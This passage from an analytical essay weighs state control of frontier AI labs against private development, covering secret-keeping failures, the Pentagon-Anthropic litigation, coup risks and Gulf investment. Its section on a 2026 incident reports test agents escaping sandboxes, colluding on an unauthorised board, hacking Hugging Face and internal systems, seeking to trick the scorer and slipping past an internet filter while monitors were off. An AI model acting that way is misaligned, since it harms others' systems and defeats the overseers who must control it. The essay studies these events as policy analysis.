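The second case is a breach of the government's system for vetting people. In 2015, the Office of Personnel Management, which kept the background checks of federal employees and contractors, disclosed that hackers had taken the records of 21.5 million people. American officials blamed China. The files covered debts, relatives, foreign contacts and drug use, information a spy would want before trying to recruit someone. If AI researchers needed security clearances, the government would collect the same information about them.

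American spy agencies have also lost their own hacking tools. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools from the NSA. In 2017, other attackers used one of them in WannaCry, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries by RAND's count, and in NotPetya, which caused over $10 billion in damage.

In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing hacking tools stolen from the CIA, and in 2022 a jury convicted a former CIA programmer of the theft. The agency's internal review found that the unit that built the tools had prioritized building cyber weapons over securing its own systems. The thief may have taken as much as 34 terabytes, more than enough for a set of model weights. The reviewers wrote that if the material had gone to a foreign state instead of being published, the CIA might still not have known about the theft.

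These cases undermine any assumption that secrets become safe once the government owns them. They don't prove that governments are worse than companies at keeping secrets, because we hear about the failures while many of the successes remain secret. The Manhattan Project hid the bomb from Germany and Japan, and a personnel office's security is a poor guide to how well the NSA would guard a data centre.

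Insiders caused the losses at Los Alamos and the CIA, and the risk from insiders depends heavily on how many people have access. If each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a spy in any year, the chance of at least one spy among 1,000 people that year is 63 percent. If government vetting halved the individual risk, the overall chance would fall to 39 percent. Cutting the number of people to 30, with no better vetting, would lower it to 3 percent. A private lab could make that cut too, although RAND's experts disagreed about whether so small a number was practical.

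A state project could improve security by classifying the research, prosecuting people who disclosed it, and giving up commercial products that keep the weights connected to customers. But it would have to bring in new staff and contractors and move the work to new buildings, which would give spies more opportunities. Aschenbrenner's unnamed expert thought that something like a government project could reduce the odds of theft to single digits, but the government's record gives no reason to treat that estimate as more than a guess.

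### When the models break out

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models escaped their isolated test environments, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another, and about 700 joined the attack. Nobody had ordered them to attack Hugging Face. The most common motive in their recorded reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

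The agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An agent with this kind of access is effectively an insider. OpenAI found that its agents did not reliably distrust instructions from other agents, so a foreign spy might recruit one just by getting a message to it. This would give a state a way to steal secrets that RAND's 2024 list doesn't include.

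OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. One of its teams noticed the message board and unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, were not running on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, the instructions and controls OpenAI uses for customers made the model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

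This suggests OpenAI failed to apply useful safeguards it had, which is different from being unable to contain its models. But the evidence comes from OpenAI, which improved its monitors after studying this attack. METR and Redwood agreed not to assess the safeguards, so their findings don't confirm the company's claims. The agents also used previously unknown software flaws, and better monitoring might not catch the next escape in time.

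Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing. In August, according to Axios, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low".

### Incapacity or restraint

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a trial-and-error stage of training) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It moved staff to security work and began requiring monitoring whenever its more capable models used tools in training or tests. Anthropic said in August that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

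No government ordered these pauses, and the companies lost time in a close race by making them. The pauses are therefore better evidence of restraint than a published promise would be, and they count against the view that only a state would ever slow down.

These pauses are still weak evidence that voluntary restraint is enough. Each company acted only after its models had reached other people's systems, and each decided for itself when to resume. OpenAI's fixes didn't prevent another failure. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models again. Stopping twice in one summer shows that OpenAI takes the danger seriously, but the company hasn't yet shown that it can control it.

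A state project would probably have hired many of the same engineers and faced the same unknown software flaws. It might have insisted on a fully isolated network, which would have helped, because the agents reached the internet through an internal service that was connected to it. Isolation also protects the weights from theft. But officials racing China could have been as reluctant as any executive to halt a promising run. The incidents are a good reason to give someone outside the lab the power to stop a dangerous test, which doesn't require a state takeover.

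### Private labs under government protection

The US government already protects secrets and dangerous materials that private companies hold. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven sets of security rules, including those for nuclear power plants, chemical works and defence contractors. Companies under these rules run their own businesses but must meet common standards, usually enforced through audits and penalties.

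For AI, they suggest that the government could vet staff, share intelligence about foreign spies and send its own hackers to test a lab's defences. Their strictest option would add a new law, inspections and the power to suspend a developer's operations. They rate it "high" for security and think it offers the best chance of stopping foreign states, though it would burden companies most. They rate voluntary cooperation "low" because it improves security only in particular areas and only at firms that volunteer. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, since nobody has tried either option on a frontier lab facing a top-priority attack.

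A lab that met SL5 could still decide what to train and what to sell, as a defence contractor with classified projects does. The government would approve its staff, and researchers would work behind guards on isolated machines, which would make the lab slower and less pleasant to work in. Aschenbrenner could object that such a lab would be private in name only. But by the definition used here, the state would have taken over only if it also decided what the lab trained and sold.

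Government protection would leave several problems unsolved. Some SL5 measures could take years to develop, and a model worth stealing may exist before they are ready. Researchers who changed jobs would still know their old lab's secrets. Strict clearance rules could exclude many of the foreign-born researchers the labs depend on, although a state project would have the same difficulty. Guards and vetted staff would not stop an agent from breaking out unless the government could also order a lab to halt a test.

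The arrangement would leave open who should command such a system and what to do about foreign investors with access to the company. It would also make the lab more vulnerable to its own government, because an agency that vetted the staff, tested the defences and guarded the building would know better than any foreign spy how to take the weights. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets.

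## Weighing the case against private command of decisive military power

If a lab kept its weights safe from every foreign spy, someone would still have to decide how to use them. Aschenbrenner thinks it must not be the lab's chief executive. His argument has three steps:

1. Force that could decide a war must answer to public authority.
2. Nobody elected the executives of AI companies, and the constitutional checks that restrain a government don't apply to them.
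3. So these executives may not command such a force.

This conclusion is only about command. To justify a takeover, Aschenbrenner also has to show that a company that is not allowed to command the technology should also be barred from developing it.

### Weber, civilian control and the chain of command

In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Others may use force only as far as the state permits, as a licensed armed guard does. The definition therefore allows for private companies that use force with the state's permission.

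Weber describes how princes built modern states by taking control of armies away from nobles who had owned their own horses and weapons. Nobles with their own soldiers could bargain with the king in a way that officers equipped by the crown could not. A lab that owned the only superintelligence would be in much the same position as those nobles.

But Weber was describing states, not recommending them. By "legitimate" he meant that people accept the state's authority, whether or not it deserves acceptance, so a dictatorship can have a monopoly on legitimate force too.

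The moral part of the argument comes from the tradition of civilian control, which holds that citizens should be able to remove the people who take them to war. The US Constitution makes the elected president commander in chief, lets Congress declare war, and forbids it to fund an army for more than two years at a time. The political scientist Peter Feaver argues in *Armed Servants* (2003) that civilians have a right to be wrong, so officers should warn them against a foolish order but then carry it out. By the same reasoning, an AI company should not overrule a president merely because it understands its model better. But a supplier, unlike an officer, has not sworn to obey, and civilian control survives when an engineer refuses to work for an arms maker.

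In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner calls his version of the argument "a sane chain of command". He describes it as Burkean, after the conservative thinker Edmund Burke, because it relies on institutions that have lasted for centuries rather than new ones. He wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, but he admits that hardly anyone has worked out what the chain of command would look like. This is a serious gap because he prefers the state for its checks, which a secret crash programme could easily escape. As he notes, even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project.

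### Use, development or ownership

Public authority over a weapon can mean three things, and the argument supports them to different degrees.

| What the state controls | Military example | Does the argument require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A missile maker can't order a launch | Yes |
| Development | The navy specifies a warship and a private yard builds it | For military systems, yes. For all frontier research, only if the research itself gives someone command |
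| Ownership | The state owns nuclear warheads, though contractors run the laboratories that design them | Only if owners could use the system before anyone stopped them |

Lockheed Martin builds missiles without choosing their targets, and few people think this threatens democracy. The arrangement works because a missile in a factory can't be used without a launcher, a crew and a target. A superintelligence might need no additional equipment or personnel to break into a network. The people running it could use it at once, so a law that reserved its use for the government might not stop them in time.

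Aschenbrenner's comparison with a private nuclear arsenal therefore gives the state a strong reason to control access to the most capable models, even while a lab is still testing them. But the state could do that without directing the research. For instance, a law could require two organisations to approve any large run of such a model, with government inspectors giving one of the approvals. The lab would still choose what to study and could still sell weaker models. The legitimacy argument supports public authority over use, and over the parts of development where someone could misuse the system. It gives little support to state ownership, because a state can own a lab's shares without knowing what the lab's executives are doing with the model.

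### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a relationship that was good at first. The Department of War gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's terms of use were looser than the commercial ones, allowing offensive cyber operations but prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

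In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the department's head of technology. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also thought existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans.

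Amodei's first reason is the kind of warning any manufacturer might give, like a speed limit for an aircraft. His second is a political judgment that the law permits too much. He may be right, but Congress has a stronger claim than a supplier to settle that question.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

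Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it up to six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. He formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "we are very close here".

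Hegseth threatened both to keep Claude in military service by force, under the Defense Production Act, and to remove it through the designation. He chose removal, as a customer might after losing patience with a supplier. That choice would make little sense if the department thought Anthropic's models would decide the next war, so it is among the better evidence that the department did not yet think so. The break was never complete, though, since the government kept discussing Mythos with the company.

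### The rulings in California and Washington

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company filed two cases on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin heard the one in San Francisco, which also covered Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything.

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The department relied entirely on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once the military had it. Lin also doubted that officials would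 have threatened to conscript a company they believed to be a saboteur. She agreed that the department could buy its AI from whomever it liked.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon in the other case on 25 September. The law in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, it covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training a model to refuse certain tasks was manipulation in this sense, whatever the company's motive. The judges said they had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

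Katsas mainly worried that Claude would refuse an order during an operation. Its built-in restrictions had already blocked tasks that government users requested, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. According to MeriTalk, he wrote that a "critical defense system" might therefore "fail to engage". He also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

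Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She said Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and had not meant it for an American company that openly built safety limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws. The courts also emphasised different facts. Lin focused on the fact that Anthropic could do nothing to a model already in military hands. By the time of the appeals ruling, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate such a model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates.

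Katsas's concern is reasonable for AI in general. Testers can't try every situation that will come up in a war, so a trained refusal might go unnoticed until it mattered. The evidence about Anthropic itself is weaker. Government lawyers repeatedly cited one incident in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Henderson is also right about how broadly the majority's reading applies, since every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

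For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Trump's wider ban and Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic remain blocked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's complaint that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

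Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. Yet Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, when it sold shares to the public for the first time. That is more than 400 times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement, so losing the military as a customer is a weak threat against a company of this size.

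### Who decides, on each side's account

Both sides accept that companies should not command armed forces. Amodei wrote in February that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". They disagree about whether a company takes part in those decisions when it sets conditions on how its product is used.

The Pentagon argues that the president and the officials he appoints decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier overrules them when it forbids a lawful use. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which sides with the Pentagon, concedes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to a vendor that stays inside a critical system while reserving control over lawful military uses.

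Anthropic says it decides only what to sell. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disliked the terms. This is a good defence as long as there is another supplier. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many. That undermines Hegseth's public accusation that Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, because if he could replace Claude, Anthropic's refusal would only lose it a customer.

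The defence would be much weaker if one lab had superintelligence and no rival came close. That lab could then decide whether the country fought at all by refusing to sell, even if its executives never gave an order. The legitimacy argument is stronger against a lab with a decisive lead than against any lab today.

One of Michael's allegations would count heavily against Anthropic even now. He said that in a December 2025 meeting, its leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. An executive who answered such a call would be deciding whether an operation could go ahead, which the legitimacy argument forbids. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. But offering exceptions by telephone, even with good intentions, is a bad way to run a war, and a fixed rule agreed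 in advance would be better.

The Pentagon's account also has a weakness. "All lawful uses" defers to Congress less than it seems to, because the executive branch's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, and in intelligence work they often do so in secret. Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary must balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). That is a good answer to a company that wants to do the balancing itself. But Congress could also permit or forbid either use by law, which would bind Hegseth, Anthropic and every other supplier. If the aim is democratic control, a vote in Congress serves it better than a contract drafted by either side.

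Katsas's reasoning also shows how authority over use can extend to development. A commander who has to know that a model won't refuse an order needs some say in how the developer trains it. The department could meet this need by specifying and testing a military version, as it does with aircraft, without directing Anthropic's research into the next generation of models.

The government's lawyers claimed much less than that in the California case. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they told the court that the designation still allowed contractors to use Claude for other customers, and even to use it under an ordinary licence to write software for a military system. None of this is a claim over what Anthropic may develop.

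### How state control could concentrate power

A president with superintelligence might not need to overthrow the government, as Aschenbrenner fears a chief executive could, because he would already be running it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, consider both dangers. They start from the fact that seizing power has always required many people's help. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep the state working, and if enough of them refuse, the coup fails. AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

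- Singular loyalty. A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only him. This is mainly a danger from heads of state and military commanders, who have the authority to order the replacement.
- Secret loyalty. Someone trains a model to serve him while it appears to serve everyone. Company executives are well placed to do this. If the model then helps to build its successors, it can pass the loyalty on to them, and some of them may end up in the armed forces.
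- Exclusive access. A few people keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons while everyone else has something weaker. The head of a lab could do this, and so could officials in charge of a secret government project.

A rough calculation shows why the first of these matters so much. If a coup needs the help of ten military commanders, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is about 11 percent. If copies of one AI model run all ten units, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance that all ten obey could be close to 80 percent. The figures are invented, and real commanders influence one another, but the difference would still be large.

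Part of Aschenbrenner's case for the state relies on generals refusing illegal orders. But he also expects robot armies, which undermines this part of his case because robots would refuse such orders only if someone had trained them to. The courts and Congress would remain, but they have no troops of their own. The state's record of restraint comes from a period when it could do very little without human cooperation, so we can't assume it would show the same restraint once it no longer needed that cooperation.

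A takeover would reduce some of these dangers and increase others. It would stop a lab's head from acting alone, and government auditors might find a secret loyalty that the lab had missed or planted. But it would put both the armed forces and the most capable AI under the head of state's control. If the labs stayed separate, several organisations could still notice an abuse and refuse to help.

Aschenbrenner could answer that separate labs also mean more people who might try to seize power. If five lab heads each had a 2 percent chance of trying and succeeding, the chance that at least one did would be almost 10 percent, higher than for a single government project with, say, a 5 percent chance. But each lab head's chance would depend on the other labs, because a rival with a similar model could help the government defend itself. Several labs at about the same level are probably safer than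 one government project, but one lab far ahead of the rest may well be more dangerous than a project that answers to Congress and the courts.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to agree on rules against AI that helps with a coup, and to check models for secret loyalties. They also want several bodies to have access to the most powerful capabilities. All of this could be done without the government running the research, though most of it needs the force of law.

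Anthropic's two limits cover uses that would help someone seize power. A would-be dictator could use mass surveillance to find opponents and autonomous weapons to replace unwilling soldiers. But contract terms are a poor safeguard against a coup. Anthropic had already dropped its other restrictions under pressure, and the department can buy from a company that sets fewer limits.

### Nationalisation from the left and its libertarian critics

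Spencer Ackerman, a left-wing national security journalist, accepts the legitimacy argument and concludes that the state should take ownership of AI companies without compensating their owners. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) treats control of AI as a question of sovereignty. He thinks the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. He also doesn't trust them to write their own rules, and criticises a bill drafted with Anthropic's support. By his account, it would let regulators block a model only if the model might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage.

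Ackerman is right that a company should not set the number of deaths the public must accept. But Congress could set a stricter limit without owning the company. Confiscation would also raise a Fifth Amendment problem, because the government must pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. And it would transfer the technology to whoever runs the government, including an administration that Lin found had retaliated against a company for criticising it. The public would control the technology only if it could hold the government accountable.

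Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, rejects both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright government ownership, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He objects to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the public to own half of the large AI companies, and to the Trump administration's reported talks about taking shares in them. He argues that competition shows which ideas work, whereas under nationalisation officials would choose which firms and technical approaches survived. He also thinks government control of communications technology threatens free speech. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

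The Anthropic case supports Thierer's point about speech. Because the company was private, it could criticise the department and sue it. The director of a government lab who did the same could expect to be fired. His point about innovation is weaker here, because someone who fears a private superweapon may welcome slower development. Competition also does not solve the problem of command if one competitor gets far ahead. General regulation might solve it, but only if it let the government stop a lab from misusing its own model.

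### Private armies and private satellites

States have often let private organisations hold military power. The British East India Company is the largest example. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600, and Charles II later allowed it to make war on non-Christian rulers. After its victory at Plassey in 1757, it came to rule Bengal and then much of the rest of India. By 1803 it had nearly 200,000 soldiers, about twice as many as the British army, according to William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019).

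Parliament responded slowly. In 1773 it rescued the company from a financial crisis and began to regulate it. The India Act of 1784 created a government board with power over the company's political and military affairs, but left its trade in private hands. The Crown took over only in 1858, after a huge rebellion that had begun among the company's own troops. So for 74 years Britain controlled the company without taking it over. It could do this because the company's army was months away by sea and never threatened London. The takeover did not give Indians a say in who ruled them, since the new authority answered to voters in Britain.

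Russia had far less time with Wagner, a private military company. It let Wagner fight in Ukraine, Syria and Africa although Russian law prohibited mercenaries, and paid for much of its work. In June 2023, the defence ministry ordered such groups to sign contracts that would put them under its command. Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, refused, and within two weeks his men had seized a military headquarters in Rostov and were driving towards Moscow. A deal stopped them after a day. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later, and the state absorbed most of what remained of Wagner. The case shows that a state will not tolerate a private army that turns on it. But the order to submit helped to set off the mutiny, and a government that announces a deadline for taking over a powerful lab could provoke resistance in the same way.

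Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is the closest precedent for an AI lab because it is a commercial product that an army came to depend on. Ukraine began using it within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022. That September, Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet, saying it would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered staff that month to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine during a counteroffensive. SpaceX disputed the report.

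This was a much bigger intervention in a war than anything Anthropic did, since the attackers had no ready substitute. Yet the American government did not seize SpaceX or declare it a security risk. By June 2023 the Pentagon had signed a contract to pay for Starlink in Ukraine, and it was also buying Starshield, a government version of the service. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said the military needed assurances that commercial systems would be available when it depended on them.

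Washington had reason to be patient with Musk because American troops weren't fighting and some officials shared his fear of escalation. It might react more harshly if a company's refusal put American soldiers in danger. Still, the Pentagon dealt with Musk's power by buying firmer guarantees, and with Anthropic's by turning to other suppliers. Turning to other suppliers works only while they exist, and the merger of the leading labs that Aschenbrenner predicts would eliminate them.

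## Weighing foreign capital and overseas data centres

The US government could stop lab executives from commanding a decisive weapon and still find that a foreign state owns part of a lab or hosts its computers. Funds belonging to Gulf monarchies have bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Gulf states are building data centres to run American models. Someone who wants the state to control the labs could make three claims about these deals:

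- Influence: foreign shareholders gain a say in a lab's decisions or learn its secrets.
- Exposure: a host government can seize the chips on its soil, copy the weights stored there, or cut off the power.
- Dependence: a lab that needs foreign money will avoid displeasing the people who supply it.

These claims can be true separately. For instance, a lab could sell shares to Abu Dhabi without putting any chips there. Each claim also describes a problem with its own remedy, so it supports a takeover only if that remedy would fail and a takeover would work.

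### Gulf money in the American labs

Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX owns stakes in all three labs, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). The AI company G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala launched MGX in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), chairs MGX and controls G42, which hosts the labs' computers. The Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, has invested in xAI.

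Companies usually announce the total for a funding round and not each investor's share, so it is hard to say how much of each lab these funds own. Darasha's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that the Qatari fund took part in Anthropic's rounds of $13 billion in September 2025, $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion that spring. The last round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so even a fund that had supplied the entire $65 billion would have gained less than 7 percent of the company. No Gulf fund came close to that. Verdict's *Anthropic raises $65bn in Series H round, reaching $965bn valuation* reports that American investment firms led the round and that large cloud companies supplied $15 billion of it.

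Humain announced in February 2026 that it had put $3 billion into xAI. SpaceX, which Musk controls, now owns xAI, so Humain's investment amounts to a small stake in a much larger company.

Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 gave it other sources of money. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company kept about $117 billion from the flotation and a linked private sale. MGX also did well, as the headline *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) suggests. Now that the shares trade publicly, a foreign fund can buy more of them without Anthropic's agreement.

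### What a shareholder can decide or learn

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. It can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block a deal or reverse a completed one. A 2018 law also allows the committee to review small stakes in companies with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board seat, non-public technical information, or a part in decisions about the technology.

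Those powers address the influence claim fairly directly, and they have already affected G42. In 2024, the committee's review of G42's investment in Cerebras, an American maker of AI chips, delayed the chipmaker's stock market listing. Cerebras changed the deal to give G42 non-voting shares, and the committee cleared it in March 2025. Similarly, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake in Anthropic in 2024, a Mubadala company bought about $500 million of it in non-voting shares.

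The committee can review investments that nobody reports, but it has to find out about them first, and it could still miss many. A fund in which a foreign government holds at least 49 percent has to notify the committee before buying 25 percent or more of the votes in a sensitive company. At Anthropic's spring valuation, a quarter of the company would have cost about $241 billion, so a fund could invest tens of billions of dollars without reaching that threshold. A second filing requirement covers investors who would need a licence to receive the company's technology. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that new export rules may exempt the UAE government from some of these filings, though apparently not its AI companies.

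Removing an investor's votes doesn't stop it from learning about a developer's models in other ways. On 2 November 2026, the Abu Dhabi state oil company ADNOC, G42 and OpenAI announced a partnership to plan oil production with OpenAI's models. Abu Dhabi investment bodies made new agreements with OpenAI at the same time, covering financial analysis and public administration, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). A customer that uses a model to run its oilfields will learn a lot about what the model can do and where it fails, but CFIUS doesn't review customers.

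Still, influence is the weakest of the three grounds for a takeover. A shareholder with a stake of a few percent can't order a training run, and knowing how a product behaves isn't enough to build it. A spy on the staff, or an agent that has broken into the research systems, could learn far more.

### Stargate UAE and Humain

On a visit in May 2025, Trump announced the UAE-US AI Campus, a 26-square-kilometre site in Abu Dhabi planned for data centres that draw up to 5 gigawatts (GW). G42 is building the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* puts its cost at $30 billion.

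| Project | Size | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first part | 200 megawatts (MW) | Due to start running in 2026 |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 1 GW | Under construction |
| UAE-US AI Campus | 5 GW | On paper beyond the first gigawatt |
| Humain's site at Oxagon, first phase | 360 MW | 100 MW under construction |
| Humain's expanded Nvidia order | 84 MW, about 27,000 chips | First 14 MW due in late 2026 |
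| Humain, all sites | 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 | Targets |

The first chips had reached the UAE by May 2026, according to its ambassador in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). Later accounts of progress differ. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the first 200 MW as almost finished, while The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) called progress on the first phase unclear in late October.

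The gap between what Humain plans and what it has built is even wider. The Nvidia order described in EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) would fill about 5 percent of the capacity Humain wants in 2027. Humain also needs tenants to justify the expense. The cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW at Oxagon, but it wouldn't start moving in until late 2027.

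OpenAI has much more computing capacity in the United States. In September 2025 it put the planned capacity of its Stargate sites there at nearly 7 GW, and it has since added to those plans. Stargate UAE would have about a seventh of that capacity when complete, and OpenAI would share it with Emirati users. The first 200 MW is about a tenth of the 1.9 GW that OpenAI says it used in 2025. On these numbers, OpenAI could lose the Abu Dhabi site and remain a frontier developer.

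Electricity is the main reason to build in the Gulf. Projects waiting to connect to the American grid total about 2,300 GW, according to The National, and a developer can wait years for a connection. In the UAE, state-backed companies plan the power stations, the cables and much of the demand together. But the Emirati grid has limits too. At full load, Stargate UAE would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres do now.

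### The terms of the chip approvals

In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made this conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not specify them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a memo by Mohammed Soliman, estimates that a gigawatt takes roughly 500,000 chips. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 70 MW, or about a third of the first stage of Stargate UAE.

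The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule of 10 July, went much further. It lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Eight American companies operating there can do the same, among them OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Google, but not Anthropic. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have the same freedom until 6 April 2027, after which they must apply to keep it unless they have become American companies. The rule doesn't define what becoming an American company means. The Commerce Department also promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX to export chips and servers to the UAE.

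According to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*, no other state in the Middle East, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, has this status. Humain therefore still depends on case-by-case approval.

Washington can reduce its exposure through licence conditions, requiring guards, inspections and reports before it lets the chips go. The July rule gave up some of this leverage, because officials cannot attach new conditions to a licence that an approved company does not need. Exporters still need a licence if they know that the chips are going to a prohibited user or purpose. Soliman wants Commerce to publish its security requirements so that businesses can plan, which would also let outsiders judge whether the requirements are any good. Even with strict conditions, once the chips are in Abu Dhabi, the main penalty for breaking a promise is the loss of future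 shipments, and a government in a short race to superintelligence might accept that.

### Seizure, theft and missiles

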